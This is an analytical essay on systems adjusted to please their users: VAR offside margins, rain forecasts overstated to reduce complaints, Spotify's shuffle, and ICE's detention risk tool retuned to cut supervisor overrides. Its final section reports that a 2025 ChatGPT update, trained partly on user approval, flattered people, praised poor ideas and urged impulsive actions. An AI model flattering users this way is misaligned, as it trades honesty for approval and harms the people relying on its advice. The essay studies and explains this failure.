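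But the number of goals wrongly allowed for each one rescued depends on how accurate the measurement is. At 100 frames a second, the timing error for the same sprint falls from 8 centimetres to 4, so a 5-centimetre tolerance is at least the right order of magnitude. If the software can also estimate the moment of contact between frames, the error is smaller still. With a maximum error of 2 centimetres, a 5-centimetre tolerance would wrongly allow nine goals for each one it rescued, while a 2-centimetre tolerance would wrongly allow three and protect onside players just as well. A tolerance meant to cover measurement error should therefore shrink as the cameras improve.

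### Whether a toe should count

The league's second reason for the thicker lines is to prevent "toenail" offsides. Elleray argued for this at IFAB's annual meeting in Belfast during the 2019/20 season. He said people in football don't regard a toe 2 centimetres in front of a defender as enough of an advantage to punish, and "the game is telling us that was wrong". On this view, the goal should stand even if better cameras could measure the offside perfectly.

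Gallagher replied that a player is either offside or onside, and that the clubs had knowingly agreed to zero tolerance. He also doubted that people's objections were stable. One Saturday, he said, everybody complained about a goal disallowed because a player's armpit was offside. The following midweek, a goal stood in a Derby match in a division without VAR, and people said it shouldn't have counted when the replay showed a kneecap offside. He added that any leeway would also have a limit, and someone would be 10.1 centimetres off.

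That last objection is weaker than it sounds. Any tolerance has a limit, but a player whose goal is disallowed just beyond it was offside, provided that the measurement error stays within the tolerance. Under the thin lines, he might have been onside. Callum Wilson could fairly say that his toes gave him no advantage, but he would have had trouble arguing that they were onside.

Elleray's argument has a different weakness, because he claims to speak for "the game". Gianni Infantino, president of the world governing body FIFA, said at the time that England was the only league where this seemed to be a big issue. If people across football do think that 2 centimetres shouldn't count, IFAB could write that into the offside law, and the same goal would then count everywhere. Instead, the Premier League applied a minimum margin that wasn't in the law.

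### Pictures that contradict the decision

When the league introduced the thicker lines in 2021/22, it also stopped broadcasters from showing the VAR placing the lines, so the public saw only the final image. Broadcasters had been able to show the process for the previous two seasons, and viewers had shared screenshots of borderline cases, which brought more criticism. Sky Sports' *Mike Riley* gives the screenshots as the reason for the change, while the league pointed out that the European Championship worked in a similar way.

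Since then viewers have had only the final image to judge by, and it doesn't show the tolerance. In November 2025 Newcastle beat Manchester City with a goal by Harvey Barnes. In the build-up his teammate Bruno Guimaraes looked slightly ahead of the defender Ruben Dias, and was in fact ahead by less than 5 centimetres. The next day a Leeds goal stood although the graphic showed Gabriel Gudmundsson's toe inside the green line. The BBC adds that, unlike in other competitions, the animation doesn't swing round to a view directly along the line, and that it often leaves unclear which part of the body decided the call.

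The row was louder on 4 January 2026, when Florian Wirtz equalised for Liverpool at Fulham. The assistant referee raised his flag, and Wirtz was so sure he was offside that he didn't celebrate. After a long check the goal stood, and the match finished 2–2. Goal reported that Jamie Carragher, a pundit and former Liverpool defender, could not believe it, because viewers could judge the positions against the penalty spot. Empire of the Kop's *Wirtz was offside but VAR still allowed Fulham goal to stand* (2026) quotes the BBC's Dale Johnson, who confirmed that Wirtz had been offside, "just". The assistant was right by the letter of the law, but the VAR overruled him because of the 5-centimetre tolerance. If the league had used that tolerance to protect the on-field decision, Fulham would have kept their lead.

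Marco Silva, Fulham's manager, said after the match that people had to believe the technology had worked. Within two days he said the club was still waiting for an explanation, as Empire of the Kop's *Florian Wirtz VAR decision results in Fulham contacting PGMOL* (2026) reports. People on social media had already concluded that there was a conspiracy.

Part of the problem is calling players onside when they are slightly offside. The league's graphics show a green line for players in Wirtz's position, and the panel's record lists Dedic as "in an onside position". That misreports a fact, like the restaurant screen that shows 5.0 degrees when the sensor measures 5.3. The league's 2025 claim that its offside calls that season had been 100% correct has the same flaw, since it presumably counts a player 4 centimetres ahead of the defender as onside. The league could instead say that Wirtz was a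 few centimetres offside and that it doesn't penalise such small margins.

Drawing the 5-centimetre band on the graphic, or printing the measured margin beside it, would fix this without changing any decisions, though it would probably bring back some of the screenshots. According to the Premier League's handbook for the season (2026), referees announce the outcome of every VAR review to the stadium except those for factual offside decisions. The league now publishes its panel's findings, but only on the Wednesday after the match.

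## Rain forecasts and music shuffles adjusted to feel right

Baseball and football changed a rule or a margin, but a weather forecaster has no rule to relax. If people dislike its forecasts, it can only explain them better or change the numbers. The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster with a popular weather website, greatly overstated the chance of rain when rain was unlikely, and one of its former vice presidents suggested that unbiased forecasts would have got it into trouble. Spotify, the music streaming service, received complaints about its shuffle button because the random order made listeners think it was rigged.

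### When 20% meant 5.5%

Nobody can check a chance of rain from a single day, since rain after a 20% forecast is unlikely but possible. To check calibration, someone has to take all the days on which the forecaster gave 20% and count the wet ones, which should be about a fifth of the total.

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared forecasts from The Weather Channel's website with hourly rain records. Each day from November 2004 to January 2006, they recorded the forecasts for that day and the next nine. They started with one place in each American state and dropped eight whose weather station was more than 20 kilometres away, which left 42 places and 169,163 forecasts.

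The Weather Channel's same-day rain forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but the low ones were not. When the stated chance of rain was 20%, it rained 5.5% of the time. This was the most common forecast, at 28% of the total. Across all same-day forecasts, the stated chance averaged 23.2%, and it rained 18.0% of the time. The gap was 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 in the colder months.

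### One meteorologist, two explanations

The best-known explanation comes from the statistician Nate Silver. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), he argues that The Weather Channel deliberately overstated the chance of rain because people curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Meteorologists call this overstatement *wet bias*. Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel told Silver that if its forecasts had no such bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". Silver also consulted Eric Floehr, a specialist in checking forecasts. According to ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019), Floehr had found that The Weather Channel and its competitor AccuWeather regularly overstated the chance of rain, while the government's National Weather Service was more accurate.

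Rose had given Bickel and Kim a more mundane explanation in December 2007. The Weather Channel's human forecasters changed the chance of rain only indirectly, by editing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, and the software apparently treated all dry chances as nearly the same. Bickel and Kim thought the bias could be a by-product of this software.

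Both explanations may be true. A quirk of the software could have produced the bias, and the company would have had little reason to fix it if it led to fewer complaints. Silver writes that the company admits the bias is deliberate, but the remark he quotes describes what would happen without the bias, not how it arose.

The evidence of intent is better for a smaller adjustment. The Weather Channel avoided forecasting exactly 50% and, according to Silver, rounded to 60% or 40% instead. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that the company did this deliberately because it believed users would take 50% to mean that it didn't know. In a country where it rains on roughly one day in five, a 50% forecast actually means that rain is much more likely than usual.

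### How a worse forecast can be more popular

The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of a probability forecast by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the true chance of rain is 5%, and compare an honest forecast with an overstated one.

| Forecast | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
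|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475 |
| 20% | 0.80² = 0.64 | 0.20² = 0.04 | 0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.07 |

The honest forecast always has the better (lower) expected score, because the expected score equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where p is the true chance and f is the forecast. The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (f − p)² is zero only when f equals p.

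On the rainy days, though, the overstated 20% forecast scores better, at 0.64 against 0.9025. Someone who remembers only the days he got wet will therefore conclude that the 20% forecaster is more accurate.

The same thing can happen with complaints. Suppose the true chance of rain is 5% on each of 100 days, and it rains on five of them. If the forecast is 5%, each rainy day brings 100 complaints and the dry days bring none, for a total of 500. If the forecast is 20%, people feel they had some warning, so each rainy day brings only 40 complaints, while each dry day brings one from somebody who cancelled a barbecue. That makes 200 plus 95, or 295. The higher forecast makes the Brier score 47% worse but cuts complaints by 41%. With these invented numbers, it draws fewer complaints unless each dry day brings more than three.

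Some evidence suggests that blame is this lopsided. In *That's not what my app says*, a public survey about weather apps, a significant majority did not consider a rain forecast inaccurate when they stayed dry, as long as it rained nearby. But people do resent false alarms. In *Tut tut tut looks like rain*, Sharp (2012) pairs Silver's account with a scene from Jerome K. Jerome's comic novel *Three Men in a Boat*, whose narrator gives up a picnic because of forecast showers, watches other people go out in the sunshine all day, and calls weather forecasting a fraud.

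Forecasters may not have looked into the matter closely. The blog Overcoming Bias quotes a seven-month study of Kansas City television stations, in which one station manager said that "accuracy is not a big deal to viewers". Every manager and meteorologist there said accuracy mattered, but none could describe any steps they had taken to measure it.

### What later checks found

By the time Silver's book came out, there was newer evidence that the bias had shrunk. Bickel and colleagues had compared 12.8 million forecasts from three providers with records from 734 weather stations, covering November 2008 to October 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts overstated rain by about 1.8 percentage points on average, down from 3.4 in the earlier study. Its forecasts for three to seven days ahead understated rain by 2 to 5 points. The new study left out same-day forecasts, so its results don't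 show whether the 5.5% figure still held.

The low next-day forecasts were still too high in at least one region. In the Southeast, it rained on 12% to 13% of the days for which The Weather Channel had forecast a 20% chance a day ahead, according to the University of Texas' *What's the chance of rain?*, which tabulates the study's results.

The National Weather Service did better, but its calibration was not as good as Silver's praise suggests. Most of its warm-season forecasts were miscalibrated by a strict statistical test, although its next-day forecasts of 20% and 30% closely matched how often it rained. It was more skilful than The Weather Channel in nearly every region, season and lead time that Bickel and colleagues compared. They concluded that The Weather Channel generally added no skill to the forecasts the government already provided for free.

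ForecastWatch's *Analysis of 2024 One-to-Five Day Out Forecasts* (2025) ranks The Weather Channel second of 15 providers, with 79.23% accuracy against 79.51% for Microsoft. The ranking does not show whether a provider's errors lean towards predicting rain.

A recent University of Reading study, described by Rhodes in *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps*, found that the BBC and Met Office apps rated rain more likely than not 17% of the time, while it rained only 12% of the time. This seems to show a wet bias, but perfectly calibrated forecasts could produce the same figures. If an app gave a 60% chance of rain on 17% of occasions and a 2% chance on all the others, and both probabilities were accurate, it would rain about 12% of the time.

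### Why a random shuffle sounds rigged

Spotify originally shuffled playlists with the Fisher–Yates shuffle, a standard method that makes every order equally likely. Spotify's *How to shuffle songs?* (2014) recounts that some users heard a few songs by the same artist in a row and asked why the shuffle wasn't random, and that the company told them it was.

Random orders contain more clusters than most people expect. Take a playlist of 20 songs, four each by five artists. At each of the 19 transitions between songs, there is a 3 in 19 chance that the next song is by the same artist. A random order therefore has three such repeats on average, and only about one order in 26 has none. Spotify attributed the complaints to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result a different one is due. Montag, in *Shuffle Algorithms for Music*, also blames a cognitive bias, but adds that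 users aren't wrong to complain, because they want an even spread.

In 2014 Spotify gave them one. The new method worked like this:

1. Shuffle each artist's songs among themselves.
2. Spread them along the playlist at roughly equal distances. Four songs should come about 25% of the playlist apart, but the program varies each gap between about 20% and 30% so that the order still seems random.
3. Shift each artist's series by a random amount, so that they don't all begin with the first song.
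4. Merge all the songs in order of position.

At some point Spotify went back to a purely random shuffle. Spotify's *Shuffle* (2025) doesn't explain why, but it reports that the shuffle had been random for the previous five years and that listeners complained that certain songs kept repeating while others seemed buried. In Vice's *Spotify Tweaked Shuffle So That You'll Hear Fewer Repeats. Thank God*, a writer with 7,000 liked songs felt that Spotify played only the same 3% of them.

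Chance alone can also create that impression. If this writer heard 30 songs from a new random shuffle every day for a year, about 1,500 of the 7,000 songs would never have played and about 150 would have played five times or more.

Spotify's remedy, called Fewer Repeats, generates several random orders, takes points off each one for recently played songs near the front, and plays the one with the most points left. Choosing this way makes recently played songs less likely to come early, so the company's statement that it isn't changing the maths behind randomness is true of each order it generates but not of the one it plays. If a playlist has three songs and the listener has just heard one of them, a random shuffle puts that song first a third of the time. If the program generates two orders and picks the higher-scoring one, the song comes first only when it is first in both, or one time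 in nine. Fewer Repeats is now the default for paying subscribers, and listeners who want pure randomness can choose Standard Shuffle.

### Serving a taste and misreporting a fact

There is no factually correct song to play next. Spotify had a normative standard, that every order should be equally likely, but it wasn't useful to most listeners, who pressed shuffle because they wanted variety. They were wrong to say that the shuffle wasn't random, but their request for variety was reasonable, and granting it led nobody to make a worse decision.

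A chance of rain is a factual claim that people use to make plans. A roofer might, for example, refuse to open up a roof if the chance of rain is above 10%. If the forecast is 20% but it rains on only 5.5% of such days, he loses about 17 dry working days for every wet one he avoids. Other people can lose out too. Rhodes reports that attractions such as Chester Zoo have complained about apps that sum up a mostly dry day with a single rain cloud, which could put visitors off. A forecaster that counts only its own users' complaints won't notice this harm to attractions.

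One way to tell the two kinds of change apart is to ask whether they still work once users know about them. A Spotify listener who learns that Fewer Repeats holds back songs he has just heard can still enjoy it. But once a viewer learns that The Weather Channel's 20% means 5.5%, he will read it as 5.5%, and the overstatement will no longer work. Spotify could also misreport a fact, if it told someone using the shuffle to draw raffle winners that every order was equally likely. Labelling the two modes largely avoids this problem.

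### Does an overstated forecast protect people?

Gizmodo's *Why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us* defends the wet bias by arguing that nobody pays attention to a 10% chance of rain, so forecasters mark it up to 20% and people end up prepared. The argument has some merit, because many people do misread low percentages. According to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), only about half the population knows what a 20% chance of rain refers to. Many think it means rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time.

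But whether someone should carry an umbrella depends on how much she minds getting wet. If a soaking is ten times as bad for her as carrying an umbrella, she should take one when the chance of rain is above 10%. On a 5% day she is better off without it, but the overstated forecast leads her to carry it. A man on his way to a job interview might mind a soaking 50 times as much as carrying an umbrella, so he should take one when the chance is above 2%. If he ignores every forecast below 20%, the overstatement helps him. The forecaster publishes one number for both and doesn't know which of them is reading it.

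The Weather Channel's forecasts don't look designed to protect people either. Rounding a 50% chance of rain down to 40% leaves people less prepared, as does understating the chance of rain three to seven days ahead, when many people are planning a weekend. The company also understated the chance when rain was likely. In the warm months of 2009 and 2010, it rained 84% of the time after a next-day forecast of 70%.

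Raising the number doesn't correct the misreading, since someone who thinks 5% means rain for a twentieth of the day will think 20% means rain for a fifth of it. A forecaster who worries about people without umbrellas could publish the accurate 5% and add advice such as "take an umbrella if you need to stay dry". The advice can be as cautious as the forecaster likes, because nobody will mistake it for a probability.

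## An immigration detention tool changed to match its officers

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to hold people it has arrested or release them until their hearings. Unlike the batters, football clubs and Spotify listeners, who complained about decisions that affected them, the officials who use this tool receive recommendations about other people. In January 2014 ICE changed the scoring, partly so that supervisors would override the tool less often. The people in custody had no such influence, and ICE didn't show the results to them, their lawyers or the immigration judges who reviewed their detention.

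### How the tool scored people

ICE introduced the tool nationwide between July 2012 and January 2013, according to its *Detention Reform*. Immigration detention is civil, so the government can't use it as a punishment. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) explains that the Supreme Court has accepted it as a way to deal with the risks that someone will miss immigration proceedings or endanger the public. The tool was supposed to measure those risks and base detention on them.

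Evans and Koulish sued the government for the scoring rules and reconstructed them from more than 1,700 pages of documents. An assessment went like this:

1. An officer asks about vulnerabilities, such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole care of a child.
2. The software checks whether the law requires detention.
3. It adds up points for danger, mostly from criminal records. Some charges count even without a conviction.
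4. It adds up points for flight risk. Past immigration violations raise the score, while family ties and a stable address lower it.
5. It rates each score low, medium or high and combines the two ratings into a recommendation.
6. A supervisor accepts the recommendation or overrides it, giving a written reason.

For people whom the law didn't require ICE to detain, the first version usually recommended release if both ratings were low. If either rating was high, it recommended detention with the option of bond, a payment that buys release until the hearing. For everyone in between, it made no recommendation and displayed "supervisor to determine".

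In a hypothetical case, a man who came to the United States in 2005 is arrested for driving without a licence. That offence adds 2 points for danger, and a conviction for another traffic offence three years earlier adds 2 more. For flight risk, he loses 2 points because his wife is a US citizen, and 1 point each because he lives with her, has been at the same address for over six months and has valid identification.

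| Rules in force | Danger | Flight risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | 4 points: low (0 to 4) | −5 points: low (−5 or less) | Release |
| From January 2014 | 4 points: medium (4 to 8) | −10 points: low (−2 or less) | Supervisor to determine |
| From February 2015 | 0 points: low (0 to 3) | Low (1 or less) | Release |

In 2017 ICE removed release from the possible recommendations, so after that no score could have got him one.

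### Correct by the rules, untested against outcomes

Each of those recommendations was correct under the rules in force at the time, though nothing about the man had changed. But the software didn't always get the rules right. Evans and Koulish found that it treated violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, though Congress had not required detention on that basis.

It is unclear whether the scores predicted anything. Evans and Koulish asked for any documents that justified the choice of risk factors and their weights, and received none. In *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), the DHS Office of Inspector General found that ICE did not check, for example, how many of the people the tool recommended for release later absconded.

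ICE replied that it had measured the tool's accuracy and effectiveness from the start. It had tracked how often field offices completed the assessment, how often each recommendation and decision came up, and how often officers overrode the tool. The inspector general answered that these measures focused on whether officers used the tool and whether it matched "the decisions officers would already make". The objection is fair, since an override rate measures accuracy only if the officers are right, and ICE had introduced the tool because it didn't want to leave detention to their habits.

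Some of the points didn't reflect danger even in ICE's own scheme. In the tool's recommendations on release, a drink-driving charge scored 7 points, as many as a kidnapping. If ICE then detained the person, the tool also recommended how secure a facility to use, and for that it scored the same charge by its ordinary severity, which was low.

### What supervisors objected to

In February 2013, just after the national launch, supervisors were overriding 25% of the tool's recommendations. The biggest cause was *expedited removal*, a fast procedure in which officers can deport someone without a hearing before a judge. The tool was recommending bond in these cases, and supervisors were changing that to detention without bond. The overrides pointed to a legal category that the scoring had not handled separately, and by August ICE had made detention the automatic recommendation for it.

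Drink-driving came second. In roughly 30% of cases with such a charge or conviction, supervisors refused the tool's recommended bond. Some field offices detained all these people automatically, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. These overrides reflected local policy, even though ICE had built the tool to make decisions more uniform across its offices. But ICE had also told supervisors that the tool did not replace local guidance on bond, so they were following instructions.

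Supervisors were mostly stricter than the tool. It recommended detention without bond for 47% of people, and they ordered it for 76%. But the tool recommended release for only 0.8%, while supervisors released 10%, many of them presumably from the fifth of cases in which it had made no recommendation.

### January 2014: rules changed to reduce overrides

The inspector general counted 228,095 decisions from July 2012 to the end of 2013. Officers overrode the tool in 21.9% of them. It made no recommendation in another 18.4%, so officers rejected about 27% of the recommendations it made.

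In January 2014 ICE lowered the scores at which the tool rated someone a medium or high danger. It also raised the severity ratings for domestic violence and most drug possession, and lowered them for petty theft and illegal re-entry. Family ties and a settled address now counted for more, and the tool recommended releasing people with a low danger rating and a medium flight risk. These changes made the tool stricter towards people with certain criminal records and more lenient towards many people without one.

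ICE told its field offices in a memo that it wanted the tool to fit its enforcement priorities and "the actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated" by officers, and that it expected fewer overrides as a result. The memo is direct evidence that reducing disagreement was a motive for the changes. ICE later told the inspector general that it had compared the tool's recommendations with field-office decisions for every crime category and flight risk factor. It said the changes of August 2013 and January 2014 had cut overrides from 21.9% to 7.6%.

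This fall is hard to interpret. The tool may have come to match officers' views better, but its recommendations may also have influenced their decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Some disagreements also stopped being recorded as overrides. In 2013, a supervisor who detained the man in the example had to override a recommendation of release and explain why. After January 2014, the supervisor could detain him without recording an override.

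In ICE's defence, nobody had shown that the original points predicted flight or crime, so experienced officers might well have known better than the tool. ICE also told the inspector general that some overrides were desirable, so it wasn't trying to eliminate them. But Evans and Koulish found that ICE based the changes on supervisors' decisions to detain people with criminal records, not on evidence that people the tool had rated low-risk went on to commit crimes. If officers had been detaining too many people, the new scoring copied their mistake.

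### 2015 and 2017: rules changed to follow policy

The next big change followed new priorities for enforcing immigration law, which President Obama announced in late 2014. In February 2015 ICE rewrote the scoring to match them. Anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 got 14 points for flight risk, when 9 counted as high. If the man in the example had arrived that February instead of in 2005, his marriage and settled address would have taken off only a few points, and the tool would no longer have recommended releasing him. Meanwhile, ICE stopped counting most signs of whether someone might abscond, including whether they had done so before, and the tool stopped recommending bond for anyone.

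One sensible change in 2015 was that the tool stopped treating ordinary traffic offences as a danger to the public, so it again recommended releasing the long-settled man. But it also counted recent entry to the country towards flight risk, and recent entry doesn't by itself make someone likely to flee. A government may choose to deport recent arrivals first, and it can say so openly. ICE put that choice into the flight-risk score, so the "high risk" rating that supervisors saw partly meant "high priority".

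In June 2018 Reuters reported that ICE had removed the tool's "release" recommendation in 2017. Techdirt's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* quotes the report, in which an ICE spokesman said that staff could still override the tool. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, told Quartz that it had made the change to align ICE's processes with an executive order by President Trump. The order called for an end to "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The "only" in that headline is slightly too strong, since ICE said in a statement quoted in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* that the tool could still make recommendations on bond.

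The best evidence on the effect of changing the tool is Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025). The change was sudden, so Hausman could separate its effect from slower shifts in enforcement. Releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool to release someone.

These results make it unlikely that ICE was only changing the tool to match what officers already did. If officers had already stopped releasing people, removing the recommendation would have made little difference. The documents and official statements about 2017 cite the executive order as the reason and do not mention overrides. The record therefore supports the view that ICE changed the tool in 2014 partly to reduce disagreement and partly because of enforcement priorities, and in 2015 and 2017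 because policy had changed.

### The New York lawsuit

ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people it rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and 3% from then until September 2019. These figures come from the complaint in *Velesaca v. Decker*, as reported in Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). The drop is steeper than the one Hausman found, but the complaint's figures cover only low-risk people, who were the most likely to lose a recommendation of release, while Hausman counted everyone.

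The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, brought the case in 2020. They alleged that the office had a "No-Release Policy" and was detaining people who were neither dangerous nor likely to flee. ICE denied ever having such a policy. About a month after the suit began, a federal judge ordered the office to go back to deciding each case individually, according to UCLA COVID Behind Bars' *Velesaca v. Decker*. The plaintiffs' lawyers soon returned to court. They said ICE was still using the altered tool and that the 2017 changes had also caused it to rate long-standing residents as high risks, according to ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*.

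A 2022 settlement between the parties gave everyone it covered the right to a fair assessment for release, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*. But in March 2025 the lawyers told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to no one between January 2024 and February 2025, as summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). A judge later ordered ICE to comply and put it under continued monitoring, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

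Most of the period covered by the 2025 motion fell under President Biden, so the pattern isn't limited to one administration. The pattern also suggests that repairing the tool would not have been enough, because an office that wants to detain nearly everyone can do so whatever the tool recommends.

### Do professionals' overrides improve decisions?

ICE never collected the data that would show whether its officers' overrides were wise. The best evidence on that question comes from bail judges, who decide whether criminal defendants stay in jail before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who see a risk score and a recommendation but make the final decision. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again.

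Overrides alone don't show how well a judge predicts, because she may simply be more lenient than the algorithm. The study therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or commit a new offence. The study compares them with the 80 defendants the algorithm rates safest. If only 12 of those would have missed court or reoffended, the judge's choices were worse than the algorithm's.

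Some of the algorithm's 80 were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. They looked at defendants below a given risk score, measured how misconduct varied with the share of them each judge released, and extended that trend to estimate the misconduct if a judge released them all.

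They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

Evidence from other professions is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and another in which doctors had no measurable justification for most of their departures from guidelines for a heart condition. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County also had good reason to distrust some of their scores. Laboratory studies of algorithm aversion can't show whether a particular professional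 is right, because he may have information the algorithm lacks.

Overrides can also reflect pressure on the person making them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three researchers found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. Afterwards they went back to normal, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

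### Copying the average and learning from the skilled

If bail officials had retuned their algorithm to match the typical override, as ICE did, they would have been copying mostly bad decisions. They also couldn't have identified the skilled judges from the override log, because skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

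Skilled and unskilled judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the unskilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Unskilled judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they were much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

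Copying people can still be useful because it can average out their inconsistency. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the information on file. Unskilled judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, but skilled judges did better than theirs, which means the model did not capture whatever made them good. Changing the points for a traffic offence or a drug conviction has the same limitation, since it only reweights facts the tool already has.

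To learn from skilled officers, a deployer would have to track what happened after each decision, identify those whose overrides improved results, and find out what they had noticed. It could then add that information to the tool, teach other officers to look for it, or give more discretion to those who use it well. This is much slower than adjusting thresholds until the override rate falls.

The bail results don't prove that ICE's officers were worse than their tool. The city had tested its algorithm on local defendants, whereas ICE had no evidence that its own scores worked, so its officers could more easily have outperformed them. ICE would also have had to decide what counted as a good decision. Bail judges have one legal aim, and researchers can check whether they achieve it. From 2015, ICE's flight-risk score partly reflected whom the government wanted to deport first, and following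 up released immigrants can't show whether an officer judged that priority correctly.

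## ChatGPT between flattery and coldness, 2025 to 2026

ICE rewrote its scoring by hand to bring it closer to what officers were already deciding. OpenAI took a more direct approach in April 2025, making users' approval part of the training of a ChatGPT model. The model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In August, the company released a model that flattered less, and many users demanded the return of the model it had replaced.

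### The version called HH

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT ran by default on GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four unnamed employees said that users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

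OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each candidate before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". A member of the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's account is milder. It says some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. If the employees are right, the company had a more precise warning than it later described.

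OpenAI put good test results ahead of a few experts' unease and completed the launch on Friday 25 April. In its *Model Release Notes*, it promised a model "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users soon posted examples of flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

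That previous version, called GG, dated from late March and had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG anyway to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was live for less than a week, so it alone can't explain these cases, which are better evidence about the longer period when ChatGPT was too ready to agree.

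### How approval can outweigh candour in training

OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals at once. The company says ChatGPT became more sycophantic in April because new thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, together with other changes, weakened a primary reward signal "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Someone shows ChatGPT a plan for a café and has forgotten to budget for rent. A candid reply points this out, which earns 0.9 on the primary reward but only 0.4 on thumbs, because the user is disappointed. A flattering reply praises the plan and earns 0.5 on the primary reward and 0.9 on thumbs. If the primary reward has weight w and the thumbs have the rest, the totals are:

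- Candid: 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w
- Flattering: 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.4w

The two are equal when w is 5/9, or about 56%.

| Weight of the primary reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.58 | Candour |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.66 | Candour |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 | Flattery |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.74 | Flattery |

A fairly small change, from 60% to 50%, reverses the result, even though the primary reward still scores the candid reply much higher. Training repeats the comparison over many prompts, so the effect of even a small advantage accumulates.

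The example also shows how changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together, which OpenAI thinks may have happened. Suppose one team gives the thumbs signal a weight of 30%. The primary reward keeps 70%, and the candid reply scores 0.75 against 0.62 for the flattering one. Another team tests a second signal, also at 30%, that happens to score the two replies as the thumbs do, and gets the same result. When the company combines both changes, the primary reward's weight falls to 40% and the flattering reply scores higher.

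Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are still useful. If ChatGPT writes code that crashes, the user's thumbs-down matches any sensible primary reward, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The ratings become a problem when a reply is pleasant but bad.

The A/B tests couldn't catch this because they mostly measured user approval, and the new signal also rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up. OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't include a sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had also relied on user preference before April. In its August 2024 release notes, it introduced an update that users "tend to prefer" and admitted that it couldn't yet explain exactly how the replies differed.

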